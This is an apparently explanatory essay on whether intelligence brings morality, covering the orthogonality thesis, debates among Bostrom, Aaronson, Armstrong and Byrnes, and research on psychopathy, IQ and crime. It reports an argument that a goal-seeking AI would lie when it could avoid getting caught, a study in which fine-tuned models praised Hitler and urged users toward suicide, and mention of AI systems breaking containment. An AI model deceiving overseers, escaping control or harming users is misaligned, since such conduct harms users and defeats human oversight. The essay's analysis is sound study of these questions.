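# Intelligent psychopaths and villains as counterexamples to a link between intelligence and morality

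## The claim at issue and what a clever wrongdoer can show against it

Some people expect smarter artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be morally better, partly because smarter people seem, on the whole, to behave better. Critics often respond by pointing to clever people who did terrible things, such as manipulative psychopaths, able criminals, and scientists who served the Nazi state. They argue that these cases show a person can be intelligent without being good, so nobody should count on a brilliant machine being kind. This argument works against some versions of the optimists' view but barely weakens others, so the versions need to be distinguished.

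### The orthogonality thesis

People usually bring up the clever wrongdoer to defend the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The standard example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

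Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or how well an agent finds ways to achieve its ends, whatever they are. He deliberately kept the definition narrow. Some philosophers hold that moral facts exist and that fully grasping them motivates a person to act on them. Bostrom answers that the thesis could hold even if they are right, because an agent might plan impeccably while lacking whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp those facts.

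The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which will be common. Bostrom allows that a very dim system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine any goal one likes.

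Psychologists usually measure intelligence with IQ tests, scaled to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15 points. A correlation (r) is a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits, including callousness, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and impulsivity. Psychologists measure it on a scale rather than treating it as a yes-or-no condition. Here, "the human link" means the claimed tendency of more intelligent people to behave more morally.

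### Aaronson's objection

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, used the link between intelligence and morality in humans to object to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in his 2023 essay *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He concedes that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips could exist, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy, literature and science and now care mostly about heroin or orgasms. But he rejects the thesis "in its practically-relevant version" and offers a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He argues that when intelligence and goals diverge that far in a person, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart".

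The name is a joke about geometry, but it also works literally in statistics. If each measure is written as a list of deviations from its average, the correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A right angle therefore means r = 0. Aaronson doesn't give a number for his angle, but one of about 73 degrees, which most people would call pretty large, means r = 0.3.

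Aaronson's main argument is that if the practical thesis were true, education would only make people better at getting what they already want, and anyone with bad values would be better left ignorant. He thinks education has also improved people's goals, and he credits it with wider sympathies, the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He allows for exceptions such as A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons. He also finds it odd that a paperclip machine would master moral philosophy in order to deceive people better, yet never apply what it learned to its own directive. He writes, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." He also argues from which side the best scientists joined in the Second World War.

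Some defenders of the thesis complained that he was attacking a stronger claim than the one Bostrom made. He had already acknowledged this and granted Bostrom's weaker claim, saying that the stronger one is what matters for forecasting.

Aaronson has since become less sure of his view, though he has not adopted the opposite one. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella* he suggested that the Golden Rule might be a moral universal that all thriving civilizations would accept, but in the comments he said he was not confident in moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. In May 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he wrote that he did not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In a comment on the post he was still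 "skeptical of strong forms of this thesis", and he later discussed it with Soares at a conference, as he reported in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*. In January 2026, in *The Goodness Cluster*, he raised the idea that human consciences draw on a logic that people did not invent, just as they did not invent arithmetic, and left readers to work out how this applies to AI.

By September 2026 he was far more alarmed about AI in general. "The wild prophecies have come true", he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, referring to AI systems that break out of containment and solve major mathematical problems. This alarm is about what machines can do, and it is compatible with believing that intelligence moves goals somewhat toward the good. The objection therefore stands in the more tentative form he gave it in 2025.

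### How defenders use the clever wrongdoer

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 defence of the thesis, opens with scientists and mathematicians. Armstrong counts Darwin as very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral and Newton as vindictive. He says few scientists ever had the chance to show real evil, and among those who did he names Oswald Teichmüller, Philipp Lenard, Ted Kaczynski and Shirō Ishii. He concludes only that the examples "hint" that high intelligence has no strong effect on scientists' ethics. The list doesn't support even that conclusion, because Armstrong chose the names for their variety, and such a list will look varied whatever the correlation between intelligence and morality.

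His main argument does not depend on the list. He calls the thesis false if taken literally, so he narrows it to the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not hopelessly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He points out that anyone who denies this must accept that, for some goal, no efficient algorithm could pursue it, no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an algorithm, and even a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal. He finds the last consequence especially hard to reconcile with what people are like.

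Armstrong then turns to machines of about human-level intelligence and argues from the range of human motives. Humanity includes saints, serial killers, firefighters, self-cannibals and the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. Human minds are also the only working model of general intelligence, and a software copy of a particular person's brain would have that person's goals. So if any human has ever had a goal, however bizarre, people could build an AI with the same goal.

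A single case is enough here, because the conclusion is only that something can exist. But the person in the case does not have to be clever. A dim serial killer is as good an example of someone with the goal as a brilliant one, and Armstrong extends the result to superintelligent machines in a separate step.

The figure appeared again in early 2026, in the title of AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The post is a dialogue with a fictional optimist, who objects that almost none of the minds anyone has met, human or AI, are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes agrees that ruthless sociopathy is a strange and specific thing to expect, and he does not answer by listing human sociopaths.

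Byrnes argues that a machine could accomplish impressive things in two ways. It could imitate skilled humans. He thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability this way, and that they aren't ruthless because most of the people they imitate aren't. Or it could have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them by any means available, which he calls consequentialism. This search turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes believes that only consequentialism can take AI far beyond what humans already know, so he expects ruthlessness unless someone invents a way to prevent it. Humans are different because evolution gave them social instincts.

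A reader objected in the comments on Byrnes's post that developers already add more and more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to language models. The reader suggested that this might produce goal-seeking machines that keep the humanlike goals they first learned by imitation. This is an engineering dispute that examples of human sociopaths can't settle. Byrnes uses the word "sociopath" to describe his conclusion, not to support it. Some people who accept the orthogonality thesis would rather drop the comparison because they think psychopaths and evil geniuses are still recognizably human, while a machine might have no emotions at all.

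### Three claims

The claim that intelligence brings morality can mean any of three things. The *guarantee* is that every sufficiently intelligent agent is moral. The *tendency* is that more intelligent people behave more morally on average. The *default* is that very intelligent machines will be moral without special effort by their makers.

One clever wrongdoer is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees morality, at least within the human range. To count as an exception, the person must have been intelligent and must have acted from bad goals, not from a mistake about the facts. A defender of the claim can still hold that intelligence guarantees morality only above some level no human has reached. Human cases cannot refute that version, but they no longer support it either.

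The claim of a tendency is much harder to weaken with individual cases, because a tendency allows exceptions and even predicts how many there should be. Suppose, for illustration, that IQ correlates at r = 0.3 with some measure of moral conduct, and that both follow bell curves. People with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would then score on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean for conduct. About 26 percent of them would still behave worse than the average person, and roughly 3 in 1,000 would fall among the worst-behaved 2.3 percent of the population. That is about a seventh of the rate in the general population, but it would still mean some 3,000 such people in every million with that IQ.

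Anyone who believes that more intelligent humans tend to be more moral should still expect to keep seeing brilliant villains, so one more example hardly weakens the claim. A critic has to show that clever people do wrong about as often as everyone else. That is why the size of the correlation between psychopathy and intelligence matters more than any biography.

The tendency in humans does not conflict with the orthogonality thesis either. Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, and the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that it is fully compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and morality in practice.

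### From people to machines

If we assume by default that the link between intelligence and morality in humans extends beyond them, it becomes evidence about something that is not human. In one online exchange, a sceptic compared this inference to reasoning about rockets. Big rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the smaller ones that start-ups build, and very small military rockets blow up all the time, but it doesn't follow that a hastily built rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V would be safe.

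The reply was that the rocket correlation has a known cause. A large rocket costs more to lose, so its builders spend more on testing it. Nobody tests more intelligent brains more thoroughly, so no similar cause explains the link between intelligence and morality in people. Anyone who thinks that intelligence and goals are unrelated in machines therefore needs to explain why they seem related in people.

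That is a fair demand, but the available explanations do not help the optimist much. One is that nearly everyone cares about somebody, and that people treat others badly because they lack self-control or wrongly believe they will benefit, both of which are probably rarer among the intelligent. Another is that clever people reflect more and give up blind faith and tribal ideology, which leaves them closer to the desires that evolution gave everyone. Both explanations are conjectures. Even if they are right, intelligence improves behaviour only through motives that people already have, so it would not have this effect in a machine that started without them.

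Bostrom gives a more general reason for doubt, which is that human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to other people, yet their brains are nearly identical in design. A correlation among humans may reflect how people happen to be distributed within the cluster, and be only weak evidence about other kinds of minds. The same limit applies to the clever villain, since he is human too.

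Engineers train language models on a vast amount of human writing rather than picking them at random from the space of possible minds, so the models may be close to human minds in the respects that matter. Owain Evans and colleagues further trained language models to write code with security holes, and found that the same models then praised Hitler and urged users to kill themselves. Aaronson took some comfort from this result in *The Evil Vector* (March 2025). He concluded that very different kinds of good and bad behaviour are linked inside such models, so that changing one changes the others. He added that the models had presumably absorbed this link from what people call good and evil, and might have learned only to play good and evil characters. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the finding as minor good news about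 relatively weak AIs.

A version of the human link also appears among machines. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable AI models agree better with human moral intuitions, and they attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training. If they are right, the correlation does not support the default, which is a claim about what happens without that effort.

### What people expect of a clever machine

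Ordinary people do infer morality from intelligence. Myers and Everett tested this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British. Participants read short descriptions of an AI (called OmegaAI in the main studies) or of a man called Tom, and then rated the AI or the man. In a study with 695 people, those who read about a highly intelligent agent rated it as more moral than those who read about an unintelligent one. The difference accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings left over after other factors (a partial eta squared of 0.11). In another study, with 739 people, a sudden breakthrough raised the agent's intelligence from very low to superhuman. Morality ratings rose for both, by 0.89 points more for the AI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

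The later studies tested whether participants only meant that a clever agent knows more about morality. Participants were told to count only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, as intelligence, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The questions separated moral competence (knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining judgments) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both, though it would increase competence more. In the last study, 365 people estimated directly how much a leap in intelligence would change the agent. The table gives their answers as Cohen's d, which here is the average expected change, measured in standard deviations.

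| Expected change | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

People did not consistently see smarter machines as less dangerous. Across the nine studies, perceived danger sometimes rose with intelligence, sometimes fell, and sometimes did not change. Ratings of imaginary agents are also limited evidence of how people would behave toward real ones, and, as Myers and Everett acknowledge, people's expectations are not evidence that they are right. But the results do show that some people hold the default position that its critics attack.

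The two psychologists use the usual example, the highly intelligent psychopath, to explain how competence and motivation can separate. They write that such people may be able to predict and match other people's moral judgments while having no moral commitment of their own. This illustration rests on the assumption that psychopathy and high intelligence occur together often enough for the type to be familiar.

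## How strongly psychopathy and intelligence are related

The familiar picture of the clever psychopath owes much to the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) gave the first formal criteria for psychopathy. One of the sixteen was good "intelligence". Bate, Boduszek and colleagues (2014), in *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample*, quote him as calling the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person". But he put the word "intelligence" in quotation marks because psychopaths often behave foolishly, according to Watts, Salekin and colleagues (2016) in *Psychopathy*.

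Cleckley worked from case histories. Watts and colleagues report that independent raters later judged all but one of his 15 cases to be of above-average or superior intelligence. But he apparently chose the cases to illustrate the type and may have picked his most striking patients, and his patients were mostly educated people of average or high social standing. Like Armstrong's list of scientists, his cases are limited as evidence because they include only people the writer found worth describing.

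Some researchers call the belief that psychopaths are brilliant the "Hannibal Lecter myth", after the killer in *The Silence of the Lambs*. In 2010 they tested the belief using data on 840 psychiatric patients from the American MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study. Patients with higher psychopathy scores tended to have lower verbal IQs (r = -.25). Eight of the twelve traits that made up the score were also negatively related to verbal IQ. Psychiatric patients are an unusual group, though, and the team called for more research before anyone generalised from them.

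People may associate high intelligence more with the word "psychopath" than with psychopathic traits. *Dangerously Intelligent* (Silverio, Lyons and Burton, 2023) cites an earlier study in which lay people credited psychopaths with superior intelligence. In the paper's own experiment, 458 people read about twelve fictional characters and judged how likely each was to have a high IQ and to have attended university. They rated the characters with strong psychopathic traits as less intelligent than the others, and the impulsive risk-takers as the least intelligent.

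### How psychologists score psychopathy

The most widely used measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare designed for use with prisoners. A trained rater gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, for a total of up to 40, and many studies count anyone with 30 or more as a psychopath. The checklist draws on Cleckley's criteria but has no item for intelligence, so a correlation between checklist scores and IQ is a finding about people and not built into the checklist.

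Psychologists group the items into two factors, each with two facets. Factor 1 covers personality. Its interpersonal facet includes lying and manipulation, and its affective facet includes shallow emotion and a lack of empathy and remorse. Factor 2 covers behaviour. Its lifestyle facet includes impulsivity and thrill-seeking, and its antisocial facet includes poor self-control and varied rule-breaking. *Sex as a moderator in the associations between psychopathy facets and aggressiveness* (2025) notes that some researchers object to treating antisocial behaviour as part of psychopathy. This objection matters here because lower IQ is also associated with crime, so a total score that counts offences may correlate with IQ for reasons that have little to do with a person's character.

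Antisocial personality disorder is a separate psychiatric diagnosis, based mostly on persistent rule-breaking and harm to others. Only a small minority of people who meet its criteria score high enough on a psychopathy measure to count as psychopaths.

### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise studies. The most detailed meta-analysis of psychopathy and intelligence has two versions, which used different methods and measures of effect size.

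The first version, a 2017 preprint, compared groups of adult men across 97 studies with 9,010 participants. The antisocial groups as a whole scored on average 0.15 standard deviations (Cohen's d) below the comparison groups, or a little over 2 IQ points. The gap was 0.12 for psychopathy alone, just under 2 points, and 0.40 for antisocial personality disorder, or 6 points.

The choice of comparison group made a large difference. Most of the psychopaths were prisoners, and most studies compared them with other prisoners, which gave a gap of only 0.11. Men with antisocial personality disorder scored 0.53 below the general population. Many of the studies were about something else, such as brain activity, and had matched their groups on IQ to rule out intelligence as an explanation. Matching removes the difference that the meta-analysis was meant to measure, which pushes the estimate toward zero.

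The second version, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019), added women, children and adolescents, and pooled correlations instead of group differences. It covered 94 studies and 46,784 people across all the conditions in its title. Total psychopathy correlated with IQ at r = -.07, antisocial personality disorder at -.13, and conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent rule-breaking in children and adolescents, at -.11.

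The two versions agree better than they appear to, because a d of -0.12 corresponds to an r of about -.06 for two groups of equal size. Both figures can fairly be called near zero, but neither means that psychopathy and intelligence are unrelated. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from -.10 to -.04, which excludes zero. On average, people one standard deviation higher in psychopathy would have an IQ about one point lower.

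The total hides larger differences among the parts. The table gives the results of Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues for overall IQ.

| Measure | Correlation with IQ | 95% confidence interval | Correlations pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total psychopathy | -.07 | -.10 to -.04 | 105 |
| Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective) | .01 | -.03 to .04 | 73 |
| Factor 2 (lifestyle and antisocial) | -.09 | -.12 to -.06 | 59 |
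| Interpersonal facet | .14 | .00 to .28 | 11 |
| Affective facet | -.16 | -.27 to -.05 | 12 |
| Lifestyle facet | -.05 | -.17 to .06 | 11 |
| Antisocial facet | -.12 | -.33 to .10 | 6 |
| Boldness | .15 | .05 to .24 | 6 |

Boldness, a trait from other questionnaires, means social confidence and calm under stress. Psychologists disagree about whether it is part of psychopathy, since a bold person may be decent.

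### Charm and callousness

Factor 1 looks unrelated to intelligence because its two facets are related to it in opposite directions. More intelligent people score slightly higher on the interpersonal facet, which covers charm and manipulation, and slightly lower on callousness, so the differences roughly cancel when a study adds the two together. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that the interpersonal facet may have led Cleckley to credit psychopaths with good intelligence. A fluent, charming patient could easily give a psychiatrist that impression.

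The affective facet matters most for the argument about intelligence and goals, because callousness concerns whether a person cares about other people's suffering. This brings it closer to the final goals that the orthogonality thesis is about. Impulsivity and a criminal record can both come from poor planning. A man who robs a shop on a whim and goes to prison has failed even by his own standards, so a link between such behaviour and low IQ may only show that less intelligent people are worse at getting what they want. Skill at manipulation is a form of instrumental intelligence applied to people, so it probably rises with IQ at least a little.

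The correlation of -.16 between callousness and intelligence counts against the view that intelligence and caring about others are unrelated in humans. It counts equally against the view that psychopaths are typically clever, because more callous people tended to score lower on intelligence tests. The correlation is more than twice the size of the one for total psychopathy, and it held for both verbal IQ (-.18) and non-verbal IQ (-.12). The positive correlation for the interpersonal facet, by contrast, disappeared when the researchers looked at verbal IQ alone (-.03).

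This gives the optimist only modest support, however, because a correlation of -.16 means that IQ accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance in callousness. In the geometry of Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle", intelligence is about 81 degrees from the opposite of callousness and 86 degrees, nearly a right angle, from the opposite of total psychopathy. The measurement may also be flawed, since a clever person who feels no remorse may be better at faking it in an interview and so receive a lower callousness score than he deserves. Nobody knows how much of the -.16 comes from this.

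### How far to trust the averages

The results varied across studies far more than chance would explain. If all 105 correlations for total psychopathy had been estimates of a single true value, Q, a standard measure of their scatter, should have been about 104. It was 604. The excess makes up 83 percent of that total, a share called I-squared, and researchers usually regard anything above 75 percent as high. So -.07 is an average of correlations that vary by group or test, and the correlation in any particular group may differ from it.

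Sex was the only factor that clearly explained some of the variation in the total scores. The correlation was -.19 in samples of women and -.03 in samples of men, and the figure for men was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A critic could reasonably cite the result for men, since most of the notorious wrongdoers in this debate are men, but the 2017 version included only men and still found a small gap. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues call their explanations for the sex difference highly speculative. They tested many possible influences and had not preregistered the analysis, meaning they had not published a plan before seeing the data.

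More than half of the correlations for total psychopathy came from prisons and similar institutions, which miss any psychopaths clever enough to avoid getting caught. If that were the main reason for the negative correlation, it should disappear outside prison. The correlation was -.08 in institutions and -.06 in community samples, a difference well within chance. Community samples contain few people with very high psychopathy scores, so they can't rule out a small number of brilliant psychopaths who avoid detection, but they make it unlikely that such people are common enough to reverse the overall pattern.

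### Other measurements

*A Meta-analytic Review of the Dark Triad–intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013), the earliest of the meta-analyses, found essentially no association between intelligence and the dark triad. The dark triad is three overlapping traits, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people). The result counts against both the idea of the evil genius and the "compensatory" idea that less intelligent people turn to manipulation to make up for what they lack. But O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children, and they did not separate the facets of psychopathy. One would expect an average of zero for psychopathy as a whole if charm and callousness were related to intelligence in opposite directions.

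Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, repeated the analysis with many more studies and found r = -.075 for psychopathy and intelligence, based on 152 correlations and 34,253 people. Michels concludes that psychopathy has no meaningful relation to intelligence, while Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues describe almost the same number as a small but significant negative relation. Both reviews drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Unlike Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, Michels found that the interpersonal facet, which includes charm, was unrelated to intelligence.

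Michels also obtained the original data from seven studies that had used the checklist or a version of it. Within each study the correlation was usually around -.1, but when Michels combined all 966 people into one data set, it strengthened to -.32. One explanation is restriction of range. If a study includes only prisoners with similar psychopathy scores, its correlation will be weaker than the one in the wider population, because the scores vary so little. If that is the reason, the true relation might be several times stronger than the meta-analyses' estimates.

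The larger number doesn't deserve much weight, because the seven studies covered different countries and kinds of offender and used different intelligence tests. Pooling them treats any difference between the samples as a difference between individuals. Michels considers the estimate from more than a hundred studies more credible. Watts and colleagues tested directly for an effect of restricted range in 1,257 American students. Correlations between psychopathy scales and tests of reasoning and vocabulary ranged from -.13 to +.06, and a standard correction for restricted range did not change them significantly.

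Small studies can't settle whether psychopathy and intelligence are related. Bate and colleagues found no significant relation among 50 students, but in a sample that size a correlation has to reach about .28 to be significant. Detecting a true correlation of -.07 four times out of five takes about 1,600 people. Much of the literature's reputation for mixed results probably comes from studies too small to detect a relation of this size.

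Nearly all of this research measured intelligence and psychopathy at about the same time. The exception is *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020), which used data from a project that had followed boys from a working-class part of London since the early 1960s. The boys took a vocabulary test and a non-verbal reasoning test at age 8, and 292 of them had psychopathy scores from an interview at age 48. Boys with lower test scores tended to score higher at 48 on total psychopathy, callousness and antisocial behaviour. The standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations, were mostly between -.17 and -.27. The interpersonal facet showed no relation to any of the tests.

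The long gap makes it less likely that lost schooling explains the relation. Psychopathic teenagers may miss school through truancy or custody, which lowers IQ scores, but that can't affect a test taken at 8. Kavish and colleagues still call the relation weak, and the men were few and from similar backgrounds. The study's coefficients are two or three times as large as the pooled correlation for total psychopathy, and they come entirely from men, which is another reason to be cautious about the figure of -.03.

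The link between charm and intelligence remains the least settled. A 2025 paper, *The relationship between psychopathic traits and executive functioning among incarcerated men*, reports that prisoners with stronger interpersonal traits did better on verbal tests of executive functioning, the abilities people use to plan and control their attention. Prisoners with stronger antisocial traits did worse on tests of holding back a response. These tests do not measure general intelligence, but the results fit the positive correlation for the interpersonal facet better than they fit the two studies that found no correlation.

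Sadism, a trait separate from psychopathy, is the enjoyment of other people's pain, which is about as clear a case of a bad final goal as psychologists measure. The website Clearer Thinking tested 701 people and found that IQ correlated at -.24 with sadism, -.20 with narcissism and only -.02 with Machiavellianism, so the more intelligent people in this sample tended to be less sadistic but not less inclined to scheme. This is one sample, and the meta-analyses found no such relation for narcissism.

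### How many clever psychopaths to expect

The calculation used earlier for moral conduct also predicts how often clever psychopaths should occur. Suppose again that both measures follow bell curves and are related in a straight line, and count as strongly psychopathic the 2.3 percent of people who score at least 2 standard deviations above average. People with an IQ of 130, which is equally far above average, will have an average psychopathy score of 2r, and their scores will spread around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The share of them above the cut-off is the part of a standard bell curve that lies beyond

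(2 − 2r) / √(1 − r²).

With r = -.07, this comes to 2.14 / 0.998, or about 2.15, and 1.6 percent of the curve lies beyond that point. With r = -.3, which is close to the figure from the pooled raw data, the share is 0.3 percent, as in the earlier example. The table also includes the case of no correlation, the correlation for the affective facet, and people with an IQ of 70.

| Correlation with IQ | Share above the cut-off at IQ 70 | Share above the cut-off at IQ 130 |
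|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| -.07 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| -.16 (affective facet only) | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| -.3 | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Psychopathy scores do not follow a bell curve closely, because most people in the community score near the bottom of the checklist. The relation also may not follow a straight line at the top of the IQ range. Michels found that curved relations fitted the raw data hardly better than a straight one, but the average IQ in those data was 93, and with the spread that Michels reports, only about three of the 966 people would be expected to reach 130. Psychologists have measured the relation mostly in people of average or below-average intelligence, so the figures for highly intelligent people are an extrapolation.

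Even so, there would be many intelligent psychopaths on any of these assumptions. If r = -.07, about 16,000 of every million people with an IQ of 130 would be strongly psychopathic, so a list of notorious cases is no better evidence here than it was for moral conduct in general. A thousand randomly chosen people with an IQ of 130 would include about 16 psychopaths at that correlation and 23 if there were none, but chance alone would commonly shift the count by four or five, so the two are hard to tell apart in a group that size. The evidence that the relation is weak comes entirely from rates measured in large samples.

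## Clever criminals and historical villains

The best-documented evidence that intelligent people behave better comes from criminal records. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by ...*, compared the intelligence test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 with their convictions for violent crime up to 2009. The men had taken the test at about 18, when the army called them up. The share of men with a conviction rose as scores fell, at every level of the scale. Among the full brothers in the study, convicted men scored on average 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points, below the rest.

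*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) found much the same among Finnish men born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records. Thompson (2015) reports in *Dull minds and criminal acts* that the study covered 21,513 men, and quotes its main result that men in the lowest three of nine ability bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by the age of 21 as men in the top three. Offending fell almost linearly as ability rose, although the trend levelled off or even reversed slightly at the highest scores (Stewart-Williams, *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*).

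In a meta-analysis of long-running studies, intelligence seems to matter most for people who have other risk factors for crime. In high-risk groups, the odds of not offending were 2.3 times as high for more intelligent people. In low-risk groups they were 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* puts the overall correlation between IQ and crime at about -.20. That is nearly three times the pooled correlation between IQ and psychopathy, so psychopathic traits probably explain little of the link between IQ and crime.

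### Why clever people have fewer convictions

Poverty might explain the link between low test scores and crime, since it could contribute to both. Frisell and colleagues express the link as a coefficient of -0.19, the change in a man's risk, on a bell-curve scale, for each step (7.5 IQ points) up a nine-point test scale. When they adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town, the coefficient barely changed, to -0.18.

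Those are crude measures of a childhood, so the researchers also compared full brothers, who share most of their upbringing. The coefficient shrank to -0.10. If a man has a 6 percent chance of a violent conviction, the first coefficient implies a chance of about 2.7 percent for a man 15 IQ points above him, and the coefficient for brothers implies about 4 percent.

Part of the drop comes from random error in the test scores. Brothers tend to have similar intelligence, so error makes up more of the difference between their scores than between strangers' scores. Frisell and colleagues calculated that a test as reliable as this one probably was would give between -0.14 and -0.17 for full brothers even if family background played no role. Family background therefore explains part of the relation, but more than half of it remains.

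Comparing brothers can't rule out impulsivity as the real cause, because impulsivity runs in families about as strongly as intelligence does. If impulsivity is the cause, criminal records are only weak evidence about people's final goals.

Clever offenders may also get away with more. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains some of their result, since less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify and may do worse under interrogation. But the effect would have to be very large to explain everything. If the Finnish men in the top and bottom bands had offended equally often, offenders in the bottom band would have to have been 3.6 times as likely to be convicted as those in the top band. Researchers have also found the relation between IQ and crime in self-reports, which don't depend on offenders being caught.

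### Oleson's high-IQ offenders

The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from a questionnaire. In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson compared 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 with 756 controls whose average was 115.4. He asked them by post about 72 offences, ranging from abusing privileges at work to homicide. For each, he asked whether they had committed it, how often, and whether it had led to an arrest or conviction. According to Quartz, the high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences, including arson, fraud and kidnapping.

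The high-IQ group also reported fewer convictions per offence than the controls. In *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, Oleson and Chappell (2012) found that, for violent crimes alone, the high-IQ group had more arrests than the controls but fewer convictions. Marvelli (2017), reviewing *Criminal Genius*, takes the results as some support for the idea that clever offenders go undetected.

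The comparison is weak, though. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society that admits only people with extremely high scores, and the rest were students at elite universities and prisoners. The controls were distance-learning students, none of them prisoners. They were also a standard deviation above average in intelligence, so the study can't show how very clever people compare with the general population. Oleson collected the two sets of answers seven years apart, and where he had no test score he estimated IQ from factors such as education and occupation.

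Relying on volunteers is also a problem, because people who have committed crimes may be more likely to reply, and some respondents may invent crimes. For *Gender Disparity in Criminal Offenses Among Persons of High IQ* (2006), Monk-Turner, Oleson and colleagues gave elite students 580 questionnaires listing 72 offences and got 133 back. One of Oleson's interviewees claimed responsibility for more than a dozen unsolved murders, but no one has verified the claim. Because homicide is so rare, a few such claims could produce the positive correlation between IQ and the number of homicides that Oleson and Chappell report among offenders.

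Oleson calls the findings preliminary. They are good evidence that very intelligent people commit serious crimes, but they don't reliably measure how often. Schwartz told Quartz that, despite the slight rise in his own data, crime among the most intelligent was still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores.

The interviews are more useful for seeing what intelligence does for a criminal. Oleson's *High-IQ Crime* quotes a prisoner who had been a management consultant and took up bank robbery at 43 after losing his job. He first did what he called a feasibility study, and the police caught him at his third bank. He used his intelligence instrumentally, presumably much as he had in consulting. But there is little sign that intelligence generally makes psychopathic offenders more dangerous. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent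 Offenders* (González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) found that intelligence hardly altered the link between psychopathic traits and aggression in 269 young Swedish prisoners.

### The scientists on Armstrong's list

Criminal records don't include wrongdoing that the state approves of. Most of the notorious wrongdoers in this debate had no convictions when they committed the acts they are known for.

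Armstrong offers four scientists as examples of genuinely evil people. All four were able, but they did very different things. Oswald Teichmüller was a brilliant mathematician, and Teichmüller theory, a part of geometry, is named after him. As a student in 1933, he led the Nazi boycott that drove the Jewish mathematician Edmund Landau from his lecture hall in Göttingen. Philipp Lenard won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905, supported Hitler from the 1920s, and campaigned against relativity as "Jewish physics". Both men did real harm, but neither directed killings.

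Shirō Ishii, an army doctor and microbiologist, ran Unit 731, the Japanese biological warfare programme in occupied Manchuria, where his staff killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Ted Kaczynski, who entered Harvard at 16 and became a mathematics professor at Berkeley, killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. A psychiatrist who examined him for the court in 1998 reported an IQ of 136 and a provisional diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. The diagnosis makes him a doubtful example of a mentally healthy, intelligent person pursuing bad goals.

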